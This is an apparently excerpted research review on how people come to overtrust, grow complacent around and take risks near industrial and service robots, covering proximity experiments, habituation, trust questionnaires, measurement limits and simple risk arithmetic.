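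Story and colleagues also varied how close the arm could come to a participant's head or hands before it swerved away, setting the limit at 0.2 metres in half the runs and 0.3 metres in the others. Average workload was 13.9 at 0.2 metres and 13.1 at 0.3 metres, but the difference was not statistically significant, and trust was almost identical at both distances.

The participants partly offset the change in setting. When the arm was avoiding them, their heads were about 0.1 metres further from its base under the 0.2-metre setting, which let the arm come closer, than under the 0.3-metre setting. The average distance between the person and the arm was more than 0.7 metres in every condition. The study therefore compared two rather similar situations, but it gives slight evidence that people respond to a closer robot by being more careful.

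They seem to have done this without much thought. Three participants said they noticed no difference in distance, and four said they were less comfortable when the robot was closer. One asked why they needed protective equipment at all, since they did not think the robot could hurt them.

Experiments with larger differences in distance more often find that closeness makes people uneasy. *Understanding Workers' Well-Being* describes one by Arai and colleagues in which people working 1 metre from a robot showed more signs of stress and fear than people at 1.5 or 2 metres. Story and colleagues cite another in which participants moved away when a robot arm came within 1.2 metres. They also describe one in which 60% of people were willing to walk to within 0.45 metres of a stationary robot, but only 38% accepted a robot coming as close as 0.5 metres to them, which may mean that people mind closeness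 less when they have chosen it.

This could matter on a factory floor, where workers often decide for themselves how close to stand. Someone may step back when an experimenter moves a robot towards them, while a worker who walks up to the same robot to pick up a part may feel quite comfortable. People's reactions to an approaching robot are therefore weak evidence of how careful workers will be when they approach it themselves.

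Closeness may have more effect when the robot is also moving fast. In *Beyond Physical Safety in Human–Robot Collaboration*, 25 people restocked shelves with a robot at three speeds and two distances, while sensors measured activity in the front of their brains. Distance had no significant overall effect on workload. High speed made the work feel more demanding and led to more errors, particularly when the robot was near. The brain measurements showed that people were working harder than at rest, but differed little between speeds or distances. The errors were in the shelf task, so they show that people performed worse, but not that they took more risks with the robot.

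The effect of closeness can also be hard to separate from the kind of work people do. In *Analyzing Stress and Perceived Safety in Human-Cobot Collaboration*, 80 people assembled products with a robot, either by taking turns or by working at the same time. People who work at the same time as a robot are usually closer to it, but they also have to coordinate with it more, and the study did not vary distance on its own. In its preliminary results, robot errors reduced trust and made people feel less safe, and faulty movements caused more stress than other failures. By contrast, trust stayed high after a faulty movement in Legler and Bullinger's group without feedback. The people in the assembly study had visual or sound cues about the robot, which may have helped them recognise the errors.

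*Assessing proxemics impact on Human-Robot collaboration safety in construction* (Albeaino, Jeelani and colleagues, 2025) has the biggest contrast in distance. Participants played a supervisor on a virtual building site where a four-legged robot was building a wall. The robot worked about 0.5 to 1.2 metres from some participants and 3.7 to 7.6 metres from others.

The two groups did not differ significantly in heart rate or other bodily signs of stress, in mood, or in how likely they thought an injury was, even though a real robot carrying concrete blocks is more able to injure someone half a metre away than someone across the site. This may be because the robot was virtual and couldn't injure anyone, and because the session lasted only three minutes. The participants also had to stand still, so the experiment could not show whether they would have stepped back.

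The one clear difference was that people looked more often at the distant robot than at the near one. An earlier experiment by the same team had found a similar pattern with drones. People may look less at a nearby robot because they are complacent, which would be worrying if it is close enough to hurt them. They may also be able to keep track of it without looking straight at it, because a robot at arm's length fills much of their view, while a supervisor has to look across the site to check on a distant one. We can't tell which explanation is right just by counting looks.

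No experiment here shows that closeness by itself makes people careless. Most recorded people's feelings, and the few measurements of behavior are mixed. People kept their heads back from a closer robot arm and stepped away from an approaching one, but they made more mistakes near a fast one. The idea that closeness makes people careless may have come from watching people who had worked near robots for a long time. If so, their experience could matter more than the distance.

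### Does caution wear off?

There is better evidence that familiarity makes people less careful. Over the 27 trials of Haney and colleagues' experiment with the virtual arm, people became less afraid and less surprised, trusted the robot more, and moved their hands faster. In the virtual warehouse, surprise declined and trust rose over 18 trials. Fear did not change, but it was already close to the lowest possible score. People's walking speed and distance from the robot also stayed the same.

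People may have moved their hands faster because they had learned where the blocks were and how to pick them up, rather than because they had become careless. People get faster at most tasks with practice, even without a robot. Their growing trust was also reasonable, since the robot kept working properly. To show that they had become less cautious than they should be, an experiment would need to introduce a fault after a long run without one and test whether experienced people reacted later than new ones.

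People do not always feel safer with more exposure to a robot. *Integrating Perceptions* (2025) predicted that they would feel safer over repeated trials, but ratings stayed about the same, both for people who interacted with the robot and for bystanders. People generally feel safe in laboratories from the start, so their ratings may have had little room to rise.

The pedestrians in *Over time and under pressure* changed their behaviour more. In their second session, they began to cross 31% earlier than in the first, looked at the vehicle 59% less, and had 56% fewer of the small skin responses that accompany alarm. Skill may explain part of this, because someone who has learned how self-driving cars behave needs less time to judge a gap. But they were also relying more on what they had learned and checking the vehicle in front of them less, which would leave them more exposed if that vehicle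 behaved differently from the rest.

Some evidence links losing fear to taking risks. *The psychology of escalating risk* describes virtual-reality experiments in which people took bigger physical risks over time as their emotional reactions to risk faded. Those whose reactions faded most also increased their risk-taking fastest. These experiments did not involve robots, and a person who grows bolder in a simulation may have correctly learned that it is harmless. Still, a worker who reaches past a robot arm every day without getting hurt is learning from a similar experience.

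In *Human Factors Considerations and Metrics in Shared Space Human-Robot Collaboration*, Hopko, Wang and Mehta (2022) reviewed studies of people working beside robots and found that those who trust a robot more tend to supervise it less. Together with the rise in trust over repeated trials, this suggests that a reliable robot could make people complacent, as they come to trust it more and check it less often. Legler and Bullinger give the same explanation for why long periods without faults could be dangerous, but their experiment, with rounds of about five minutes, was too short to test it. Participants were no more likely to disregard a fault in the third cycle of a round than in the first.

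Factory workers describe getting used to robots quite quickly. In *Filtering Touch*, an observation and interview study of people who work with industrial robots, operators recalled hesitating at first to move into a robot's path in case it hit them. One said that before long he did not "think about it anymore". Another said older machines would keep closing even if his hand was inside, but described robots as "much more advanced and aware of you".

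This operator may well have been right that the robot was safer than the old machine, which he knew would crush anything in its way. But he entered the robot's path because he believed it would detect him, and that protects him only if its sensors work and it is set up to stop. The interviews don't establish whether the operators also stood closer or checked less often once they stopped worrying, and none of these experiments followed workers for the months or years over which such habits might form.

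## How are overtrust and risk-taking measured, and what do the measures miss?

A factory operator who no longer thinks about the robot beside him may trust it too much, or he may be right that it will stop. To find out, a researcher would need to know how often the robot really fails, how often the operator thinks it fails, and how much a failure would harm him. Researchers rarely collect all three. They usually record what people say about a robot or do near it, and have to infer the rest.

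### A benchmark for overtrust

Suppose people earn money by assembling parts beside a virtual robot arm, and a part rolls into the arm's path. They can press a stop button and fetch the part safely, which takes longer, or reach past the moving arm. The arm should stop for a hand, but 4% of the time it doesn't, and a collision costs the person $5. A reach therefore costs 20 cents on average (0.04 × $5).

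Dana overtrusts the arm. She thinks it fails only 0.5% of the time, which would make the average cost of reaching 2.5 cents, so she reaches to save time worth 10 cents. The true rate is 4%, which makes the average cost 20 cents. Eli knows the true rate, but he gets a bonus for speed, so the same delay would cost him 30 cents. He reaches too, and for him the risk is worth taking on average.

The break-even failure rate is the value of the time saved divided by the cost of a collision, which is 2% for Dana and 6% for Eli. Dana's mistake changes what she does because the true rate is above her break-even point and her estimate is below it. If Eli also believed the rate was 0.5%, he would be just as wrong as Dana, but correcting him would not change what he did.

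Researchers could distinguish these cases with an experiment that changes one thing at a time. They would show one group the arm's true failure rate, halve what the saved time is worth for a second, and point out the stop button to a third. A fourth group would do the task unchanged. The table also includes Farid, who would rather stop the arm but hasn't noticed the button.

| | Dana | Eli | Farid |
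|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged task | Reaches | Reaches | Reaches |
| True failure rate shown | Stops the arm | Reaches | Reaches |
| Saved time worth half as much | Reaches | Stops the arm | Reaches |
| Stop button pointed out | Reaches | Reaches | Stops the arm |

With the lower bonus, Eli would save only 15 cents by taking a risk that costs him 20, but Dana would still save 5 cents by taking a risk she believes costs her 2.5. Each participant would do only one version, so the researchers would compare the share of each group that reaches. If showing the failure rate cut that share sharply and halving the bonus hardly changed it, most of the reaching would be due to overtrust.

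Asking people to estimate the failure rate as a percentage would also help. Asking beforehand might make them think about a failure they would otherwise ignore, so the researchers could ask half of them before the task and half afterwards, and check whether the early question changed what people did.

### Trust questionnaires

The most common questionnaire dates from 2000, when Jian, Bisantz and Drury published 12 statements about trust in automation. People rate each one from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven statements express trust, such as "The system is dependable", and five express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system". Some researchers reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all 12 into a single trust score. Others keep separate averages for trust and distrust.

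Combining trust and distrust ratings into a single score can hide differences that matter for safety and that separate scores would show. Someone who rates every trust statement 6 and every distrust statement 4 gets a single score of 5.17, as does someone who averages 5 for trust and 2.6 for distrust. The first person has more confidence in the robot but is also more suspicious of it, and might use it while keeping an eye on it.

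Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested a questionnaire with 1,485 people who watched trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems. A single score did not fit the answers, but separate scores for trust and distrust fitted acceptably. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, found a similar division, except that the statement "I am wary of the system" belonged about equally to the trust and distrust groups. This may be because people can sensibly be wary of a machine they trust, as anyone working beside a heavy robot arm should be.

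Jian's statements could apply to any automated system, but fear of injury matters more when a person and a robot share a workspace. *The Development of a Scale to Evaluate Trust in Industrial Human-robot Collaboration* (Charalambous, Fletcher and Webb, 2015) therefore presents a questionnaire for industrial robots. The researchers interviewed 21 people who had taken pipes from two robot arms, and turned their answers into 24 statements. Then 155 people rated the statements from 1 to 5 after working with one of three industrial robots. The researchers dropped the statements that fitted poorly with the rest, which left ten.

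Four of the ten items are about safety, such as "I was comfortable the robot would not hurt me". Four are about whether the robot and its gripper are reliable, and two are about how the robot moves and how fast it picks things up. The researchers checked whether answers within each group were consistent using Cronbach's alpha, a statistic for which 0.7 is a common minimum. Alpha was 0.80 for safety, 0.71 for reliability and 0.61 for movement, so the movement score is the least dependable.

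Answers to a questionnaire may be consistent with one another and still not measure trust. The HRI Scale Database's *A Scale to Evaluate Trust in Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) scores the questionnaire at 85%, because it met 11 of 13 guidelines. It failed one because the researchers reported no test of validity, meaning evidence that the scores relate to other things as trust should. It failed the other because they had about six people per original statement, and the guideline calls for at least ten.

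The three robots could lift 20, 45 and 200 kilograms, but the people who worked with them gave them similar ratings, averaging about 4 out of 5 on the original 24 statements. People may have trusted all three equally because a laser scanner kept them safely apart from the robot in every trial. But because the ratings were similar, we can't tell from these trials how far the scores would fall for a robot that deserved less trust.

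Neither questionnaire can detect overtrust on its own, because a worker who strongly agrees that a robot won't hurt them might be right about one robot and dangerously wrong about another. The Trust Perception Scale, a longer questionnaire for robots, comes closer because people estimate what percentage of the time the robot does various things. If someone says a robot was reliable 95% of the time, a researcher can check that against the robot's record. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) contrasts these judgements of performance with the industrial questionnaire, which is more about how people felt during the work.

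*Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), a review of studies with robots, found that 26.5% of the studies relied on questions the researchers had written themselves and 20.6% on validated questionnaires. Researchers' own questions are quick, but they make it hard to compare experiments.

The timing of trust questions also matters. In *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), people rated their trust during a task and filled in a longer questionnaire afterwards. For those with a robot partner, the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.40, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was not significant for those with an AI or human partner. A questionnaire at the end of an experiment may therefore be a poor measure of how much someone trusted the robot when they took a risk.

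### Does stated trust predict what people do?

Stated trust strongly predicts what people say they would do. McGrath and colleagues had 270 people read about an AI product, such as a self-driving car, that had performed well or badly. Their trust scores, together with their background and the version they had read, explained between 73% and 88% of the variation in how willing they were to use the product. But "I can trust the system" and "I would follow the system's recommendation" are similar statements, and people rated both within minutes of each other without having to act on either answer.

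Stated trust and behavior are less closely linked when people make an actual choice. In the maze experiments by Robinette and colleagues, the correlation between saying that one trusted the robot and choosing it for the second maze was 0.75 when participants imagined an emergency, but only 0.42 when they were playing for a bonus. In the bonus version, 42 of the 60 people whose robot had guided them badly chose it again. Twenty of those 42 did not say that they trusted it, so treating the choice as a measure of trust would have misclassified them. Twelve of the 20 said they were curious.

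People can also mean something unexpected when they answer questions about trust. One person in the imagined emergency refused the robot's help but agreed that they had trusted it, explaining that they trusted it not to find the exit. Another, in the bonus version, trusted the programmers but not the robot.

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) reviews 30 ways to measure trust and concludes that what people report doesn't consistently match what they do. People can distrust a machine and still depend on it, for instance when they are too busy to do its job themselves. Similarly, people in the Hertfordshire study rated the faulty home robot as less trustworthy than the working one but obeyed it about as often. On this evidence, stated trust predicts behaviour better when people are free to refuse and care about the result, but the mazes are the only direct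 comparison here, and the two versions used different groups of people.

### Choices, boundaries and stopwatches

Researchers usually record only whether each person followed the robot, and report the share who did. Wagner and colleagues prefer all-or-nothing choices because people tend to pick the middle of a rating scale, and because some real decisions have no middle option. But someone who hesitates for ten seconds and then follows gets the same score as someone who follows at once.

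Kohn and colleagues describe earlier work suggesting that people rely on a machine when they trust it more than themselves. A lost visitor may follow a guide robot they consider mediocre, while a caretaker who knows the building may ignore an excellent one. Tolerance for risk also affects whether people rely on a robot, and Wagner and colleagues regret that they did not measure it before their experiments.

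Researchers also need to know where people would go without a robot to tell what difference it makes. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) describes a virtual-reality experiment with this comparison. A robot shows participants round a university building and makes two obvious navigation errors. Then a gunman attacks. The robot switches itself off for some participants. For the others, it recommends hiding and later tries to lead them to a distant exit near the gunman, although safer exits are nearby.

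The researchers count it as overtrust when people underestimate how likely advice is to be bad or how much harm it could do. But they measure overtrust by how far people follow the advice, which doesn't show what people estimated. Some of the advice is also less obviously bad than the rest. For example, the room contains a large whiteboard that the researchers call an ideal hiding place, so a person who hides behind it might have done the same without a robot. The group whose robot switches off should show how common that is.

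Boundary crossings, as in the drone experiment by Chang and colleagues, are easy to count because motion tracking records where people walk. A crossing shows that someone broke a rule, but the danger depends on where the robot was and how fast it was moving. Researchers could record both at the moment of crossing, but they would still miss people who overtrust a robot without leaving their own area, such as someone who never checks whether the robot has stayed in its area.

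A cut-off, such as Legler and Bullinger's 8.5 seconds, reduces a range of times to two categories. It is safer to publish all the times and show how the conclusion changes with the cut-off.

Response times are also ambiguous. Kohn and colleagues note that researchers interpret a quick decision to accept a machine's advice as a sign of trust, but they also interpret a slow response to an alarm as trust, reasoning that the person did not expect trouble. Both interpretations are plausible, but the evidence is mixed. A slow response could just as well come from tiredness or a second task.

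### Glances, distance and the body

Eye trackers record how often and for how long a person looks at a robot, and researchers usually treat fewer looks as a sign of more trust. Kohn and colleagues caution that a look is evidence about trust only if the robot's behaviour matters at that moment. Someone may look at the robot because it is moving or because the next part they need is behind it.

To judge whether a worker looks at a robot often enough, we need to know how often the robot fails and how much harm a failure could do. Suppose a fault takes four seconds to become dangerous, and a worker looks up briefly every ten seconds. If faults begin at random moments, the worker will notice only 40% of them in time. Looking up that rarely could be complacent beside a robot that fails every day, but reasonable beside one that fails once in ten years and can only bruise a finger.

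Distance from the robot is also an imperfect measure of risk-taking, especially when averaged. A worker who stays 2 metres away all day has the same average as one who spends 90% of the day 2.2 metres away and the rest with a hand 20 centimetres from the gripper. For safety, the closest distance and the robot's speed at that moment are more useful than the average, but neither shows whether the worker knew how dangerous it was.

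Physiological measures don't rely on what people report, but they mostly record how aroused someone is. Electrodes on the hand detect sweat, which increases with fear but also with excitement and mental effort. Heart rate rises with stress and workload. Readings from a person in a hurry may therefore look like fear of the robot, while a calm person may be overtrusting the robot or may know that its power is off. Kohn and colleagues advise against using sweat or heart rate as the main measure of trust, and consider brain recordings promising but still experimental.

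Some researchers combine several signals. *Modelling and Measuring Trust in Human–Robot Collaboration* describes an experiment in which researchers recorded the brain activity, sweat, breathing and eyes of 50 people playing a modified "Inspector game", to separate their general disposition to trust from what they learned during the game. In their survey, Rezaei Khavas and colleagues describe a program that sorts people into three levels of trust using their faces, voices, heart rates and self-reports. Because the program uses the self-reports, it can't independently check them. Rezaei Khavas and colleagues also note that there is no common standard for judging how accurate such models are.

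### Interviews

Interviews are the best way to discover that someone saw no alternative or thought the equipment was broken, because a researcher who hadn't thought of these explanations wouldn't include them in a questionnaire. Researchers sort the answers into themes and often check whether other people would sort them the same way. For the interviews used to develop the industrial questionnaire, the average agreement was 0.69, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

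The wording of a question can suggest its answer. Charalambous and colleagues asked, "How did the appearance of the robot influence your trust?", which assumes that it did. Fifteen of the 21 people mentioned appearance. But the researchers dropped the only statement about the robot's design from the final questionnaire, and concluded that appearance was not a major contributor to trust in industrial robots.

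People may also come up with their reasons afterwards, as Wagner and colleagues suspect the Georgia Tech volunteers did. A more neutral question, such as "What did you think would happen if you went the other way?", would at least show whether the person had considered another route.

### What small samples can show

All 26 people in the main Georgia Tech experiment followed the robot, but the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of all such people who would follow it runs from about 87% to 100%. The lower limit is the share q at which the chance of all 26 following, q^26, is 2.5%. Only 13 of the 26 had seen the robot make a mistake, and for them alone the interval is wider, from about 75% to 100%.

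The interval also depends on whom the researchers count. Two other people stayed in the conference room during the alarm. If they count as not following the robot, the result is 26 out of 28 people, and the interval becomes roughly 76% to 99%.

In the drone experiment, five of 20 people crossed, and the same method gives an interval of about 9% to 49%. Five or more people would cross in only one such experiment in 40 if the true rate were just under 9%, and five or fewer would cross in only one in 40 if it were 49%.

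Three of the ten people in the turn-taking group crossed, compared with two of the ten who shared the space with a flying drone. With five crossers in total, that is the most even split possible. If the true crossing rates were the same, five crossers would split three to two, in either direction, 70% of the time. But the experiment doesn't show that the rates are the same. By a standard approximate method, the true rate in the turn-taking group could be anything from 26 percentage points lower than in the drone group to 44 points higher. Researchers would need about 290 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference between 20% and 30%.

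Detecting a larger effect takes fewer people. In the experiment with Dana and Eli, 58 people per group would give the same chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 25% in the share of people who reach past the arm.

Counting events instead of people can make a small experiment look larger than it is. Each of Legler and Bullinger's participants faced four faults, but someone who ignores one fault will probably ignore the next, so four faults from one person are weaker evidence than one fault from each of four people. All these intervals allow only for chance in who took part, not for the possibility that students in a laboratory behave differently from workers in a factory.

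### Laboratories and hidden operators

Ethics boards limit how much real danger participants can be exposed to, so most experimenters put money at stake instead. Wagner and colleagues found that this was often not enough to make people weigh the risk. Participants may not actually lose any money, either. For example, Robinette and colleagues paid everyone in the bonus version of their study the full amount, though participants did not know this when they chose.

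Participants who assume that a university won't let them get hurt may have a low opinion of the robot and still judge correctly that following it is safe. A researcher who records this as overtrust is comparing their behaviour with the danger in the fictional scenario rather than the actual danger. It would help to ask participants how likely they thought they were to be harmed during the experiment itself.

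The hidden operator in a Wizard-of-Oz study can stage a fault at a chosen moment and prevent a real accident. But the operator's timing varies, and a robot that takes one scripted wrong turn has no true failure rate to compare with a participant's estimate. Researchers could create a known rate by scripting many trials with a fixed share of failures and letting participants see enough trials to learn it.

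Participants are usually students, and most have little experience with robots. Of the 155 people who helped develop the industrial questionnaire, 99 had never worked with robots or automation, and none took part as a factory worker. Charalambous and colleagues recommend testing the questionnaire on people who know industrial robots well. Such workers might be more careful because they know what a robot arm can do, or less careful because they have seen it stop many times, so there is no simple way to correct the student results.

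### Do virtual and physical results agree?

Virtual reality lets researchers stage dangers that would be unacceptable in a real building and record where participants move and look. Holbrook and colleagues also measure participants' pupil size and how hard they grip the controllers. They let participants explore freely before the attack and tell them they can use any exit, which makes it harder to argue that people follow the robot only because they think they have to. The team is adding a suit that delivers electrical stimulation, so that a simulated injury causes real pain.

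Holbrook and colleagues write that people in their simulation behaved much like those in earlier physical experiments, but they give no figures for the comparison. In the evacuation experiments, however, people followed a robot that had made a mistake less often in the virtual offices than in the real corridor, and Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that the real and simulated results conflict.

Whether on-screen and in-person studies agree seems to depend on what the researchers measure. People understood a robot's signals about equally well in both settings, and in the experiment about drone strikes they trusted a robot's advice equally in both. But they were more willing to throw books away for a robot in the room than for one on a video link. A simulation may be good enough for studying whether people understand or believe a robot, but less reliable when the physical presence of a robot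 or real smoke influences how they act.

The evacuation comparisons can't confirm this, because people in the virtual offices also got different instructions from people in the real corridor. Participants saw the virtual offices on ordinary computer screens, so the comparisons also don't show how well a headset would reproduce the corridor. A fair test would randomly assign people to a real building, a headset or a screen, with the same floor plan, the same robot errors and the same wording about whether they were free to leave.

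## Why would someone accept a risk to save a minute?

Suppose a worker can fetch a part by walking round a robot's area or straight across it, and crossing saves a minute. As with the reach past the virtual arm, the shortcut is worthwhile on average if the time saved is worth more than the chance of an injury times its cost. If, for illustration, a minute is worth $0.50 and an injury costs $50,000, the break-even risk is 0.50 ÷ 50,000, or 1 in 100,000 per crossing.

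Most people would dismiss a risk of 1 in 100,000, but few workers would cross only once. Someone who crosses 50 times a shift and works 240 shifts makes 12,000 crossings a year. Their chance of at least one injury in that year is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^12,000 ≈ 11%

Over ten years, the chance of injury is about 70%. The minutes saved add up to 200 hours a year, or five working weeks. At the break-even risk, those hours are worth $6,000, the same as the average yearly cost of the injuries. A single crossing looks trivial, but making a habit of it means taking a large risk to save a lot of time.

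The break-even point also depends on what counts as a cost. Suppose one in a hundred of these injuries killed the worker, and a death counted as a $10 million loss, roughly the scale US regulators use. The average cost of an injury would rise to about $150,000, and the break-even risk would fall to 1 in 300,000.

### What a safe record can show

Workers rarely know the real risk, so they have to judge it from experience. If the risk per crossing is p, the chance of n safe crossings in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper limit on the risk of roughly 3/n. After 300 safe crossings, which take six shifts, a worker can rule out only risks above about 1%, a thousand times the break-even point. Ruling out risks above 1 in 100,000 would require 300,000 safe crossings. That would take 25 years, and the record would be of little use if anyone moved or reprogrammed the robot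 in the meantime.

Even a dangerous shortcut looks safe to most of the people who take it. If the risk of harm were 1 in 10,000 per crossing, ten times the break-even point, 97% of workers would make their first 300 crossings unharmed, and 30% would get through a whole year. A newcomer who asks colleagues about the shortcut will hear mostly from workers it hasn't harmed, especially if the injured have left.

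An employer can learn much more about the risk than any one worker can. Together, a hundred people with this habit make 1.2 million crossings a year and, at the break-even risk, would suffer about 12 injuries.

### Small risks on paper and on the floor

People may be too cautious about a small risk when they know its probability. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, asked 30 people to imagine returning a rental car as a traffic light turned yellow. If they stopped, they would pay a fine for being late, but if they accelerated and the light turned red, they would get a $500 ticket. Most chose to stop even when the chance of a red light was only 5% and accelerating would have cost less on average. Most also chose to stop when they had only eight seconds to decide.

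In a second task, people chose which tower of cups to build with a robot arm. A stable tower always earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood but collapsed 80% of the time, averaging 21 points. In the laboratory, participants built the stable tower in 75% of trials. Kwon and colleagues call this choice suboptimal, but it gave up only one point on average, so it may just show a mild dislike of gambling.

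They explain both results with prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people act as if small probabilities were larger than they are. For losses, the model replaces a probability p with

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

With δ at 0.69, a common estimate, a 5% chance counts as about 11%, and a chance of 1 in 100,000 counts as about 1 in 2,800. The $0.50 crossing would then seem to cost nearly $18. Taken literally, the model predicts that workers will refuse shortcuts they ought to take. Applying the formula to such tiny risks is questionable, though. Kahneman and Tversky, the psychologists who developed prospect theory, thought that people either exaggerate very unlikely events or ignore them.

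Which of these happens probably depends on how people learn about the risk. The drivers read that the light turned red 5% of the time, or for 19 of the last 380 cars, and the tower builders saw towers fall. A worker who has crossed safely 300 times has neither been told the odds of an accident nor seen one. This may be why people can be overly cautious about risks they read about but casual about similar risks they live with.

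### How one shortcut leads to the next

Taking a risk without being harmed also changes how it feels. In *Escalating risk-taking is linked to emotional habituation* (Haj-Ali, Glickman and Sharot, 2025), 160 people rode a virtual lift several hundred feet up to a plank, which lined up with a real plank on the laboratory floor. On each of 15 trials, they had 20 seconds to do whatever they liked, and the researchers recorded how far they walked along the plank. People walked further as their anxiety and excitement faded over the trials.

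Risk-taking tended to grow fastest in people whose feelings faded fastest. The researchers found no credible evidence that people's initial feelings or general anxiety made a difference, so a nervous new worker may stay careful no longer than a relaxed one.

Haj-Ali and colleagues suggest that fading anxiety makes people less cautious, while fading excitement makes them look for a bigger thrill. Only the first explanation seems relevant to someone crossing a floor for the 300th time to fetch a part. The link is also a correlation, so walking further might have dulled people's feelings rather than the reverse. Nobody gained anything by walking further, so the experiment shows that risk-taking can grow without a reward, but not how much risk people will take to save time.

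A small pilot experiment comes closer to work beside a robot. Kim and Ahn (2020), in *Using a Virtual Reality-based Experiment Environment to Examine Risk Habituation*, had three graduate students sweep debris from a virtual road while a street sweeper drove back and forth behind them, sounding an alarm as it approached. At first, all three looked round as soon as they heard the alarm. On average, they let the machine come about 10, 14 and 54 centimetres closer with each pass before they looked. The student who changed fastest ignored the sweeper on 10 of 22 passes.

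The students said they stopped paying attention once they were concentrating on finishing and had begun to believe the machines would not hurt them. One stopped hearing the alarm when he felt short of time. He had been thinking about the trucks in the next lane at the start, but later crossed the line to reach some debris without noticing he had done so.

These results come from three people with no comparison group, so they can't show how common such changes are. They do show how someone's reasons for taking a risk can change. A worker may weigh the danger before the first crossing and decide to accept it. By the 300th, they may believe that the robot always stops, which could be overtrust, or they may no longer be looking at it, which could be complacency. Because repeating a decision is easier than making it again, they may keep crossing even though their original reasons have changed.

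### Machines that nearly always work

A worker who watches the robot while crossing has some chance of getting out of its way, but complacency removes that chance. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019), which presents a questionnaire about people's tendency towards complacency, notes that definitions generally count too little checking as complacency only if performance also suffers. Under such definitions, a worker who never looks at a robot is not complacent until something goes wrong. Counting the missed checks makes more sense for safety, since the accident may come years later.

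People are more likely to become complacent with highly reliable systems, particularly ones that don't explain their actions. In one experiment, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but they still caught fewer than people doing the same job by hand.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency in both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. The review also covers automation bias, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice or miss a problem because the machine did not alert them to it. Training and instructions did not prevent this bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. A worker can therefore know that a robot's sensors sometimes fail and still assume there is no danger when the robot gives no warning.

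Most of this research is about people watching displays and using decision aids, so it is unclear how far it applies to someone whose own hand is in danger. Fear of injury could keep people alert for longer than fear of missing a signal on a screen. But students in Kim and Ahn's study became less alert to a machine driving straight at them, though this was in a simulation.

### Leaving the check to someone else

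People may also put less effort into a check because they share responsibility for it with a teammate. Psychologists call it social loafing when people make less effort in a team than they would alone. *Lean back or lean in* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested whether this happens when the teammate is a robot.

Researchers asked 42 students to find scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards. The pictures were blurred except for a small square that moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record where people searched and for how long. Some students worked alone. The others believed that Panda, an industrial robot arm, had checked the boards first, though its inspection was staged. They saw red marks around the defects it had supposedly found and had to look for any it had missed.

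The marks were perfect in the first three of four blocks, but in the last block, five of the 24 defects had no mark. Students working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, while those working after the robot found 3.3. The students working after the robot therefore missed about one more defect on average, which was more than twice as many (1.7 compared with 0.8).

The students who worked with the robot searched about as much of each board as the others, took about as long, and said they had tried just as hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that these students moved the square over the boards as before but paid less attention to what it revealed. Similarly, a worker about to step into a robot's path might look towards the arm out of habit without taking in what it is doing.

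The students who worked with the robot also felt as responsible for the task as those who worked alone, which counts against shared responsibility as the explanation. It is at least as likely that they had learned to expect the robot to be right, since it had marked all 72 defects before the last block. By the 3/n rule, that record rules out only a miss rate above about 4%, but most people would conclude from it that there was little left to find. The students working alone also had far more practice, because they had spent three blocks finding defects themselves while the robot left the others none to find.

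The result is also less certain than it looks. The test statistic, a Z of −1.83, gives a p-value of about 0.07 in the usual two-sided test. The published value of 0.029 makes sense only for a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. Such a test is defensible because Cymek and colleagues had predicted that the robot group would perform worse, but the experiment needs repeating with more people. An earlier experiment, in which people filled gift bags alone or with a human or robot partner, found no difference in performance.

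Even with the lapses, checking after the robot worked well. Students working alone found about 80% of the defects. The robot and its human checker together would have found about 98%, assuming the students left the robot's correct marks in place. Relying on a good machine can improve the overall result while making the human check weaker than a safety engineer had counted on. A weaker check matters most when the human is there to catch the machine's rare failures.

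In Gizmodo's *Humans Are More Likely to Slack Off When Working With Robots*, Onnasch suggests that people lose much more motivation in long shifts of routine work with little feedback. Her experiment lasted about 90 minutes, so it could not test this.

### Being urged to carry on

Some people take a risk because someone tells them to. On a factory floor, the person telling them is more likely to be a supervisor than a robot, but a robot's encouragement can also have an effect. In *The Robot Made Me Do It*, Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues (2021) had 180 students inflate 30 balloons on a computer screen. Each pump earned a penny, but if a balloon burst, the student lost that balloon's earnings. A third of the students played alone, a third played beside a humanoid robot that only gave the instructions, and a third played beside a robot that also made remarks such as "Why did you stop pumping?"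 when they stopped before 50 pumps or after a balloon burst.

Students who got this encouragement pumped about 1.2 times as much as the others. The quiet robot made almost no difference, so the effect came from the encouragement rather than the robot's presence. The analysis of pumps overstates how certain the effect is because it ignores most of the variation between people, but the encouraged students also earned significantly more money.

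They earned more because the robot's advice was good. Each balloon could take up to 128 pumps and was equally likely to burst at any of them, so someone who always stops at k pumps earns an average of k × (128 − k)/128 pence per balloon, which is highest when k is 64. The robot was encouraging cautious people to make a better bet, as a supervisor might encourage a worker who was needlessly afraid of a slow, light robot arm.

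More worryingly, students playing alone pumped about a fifth less on the next balloon after a burst, while those with the encouraging robot did not cut back. If the same happens at work, a near miss may do less to change the behaviour of someone whose supervisor keeps telling them to hurry. The experiment can't show that, because the students could lose only a little money. The robot also wasn't clearly an authority. Hanoch and colleagues describe its influence as peer pressure, and the students may have followed its remarks because they sounded like hints about how to do well.

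### Do people use up their protection?

Risk compensation is the idea that people become less careful when they are better protected. It differs from overtrust because someone who takes more chances when they really are better protected may have judged the risk correctly.

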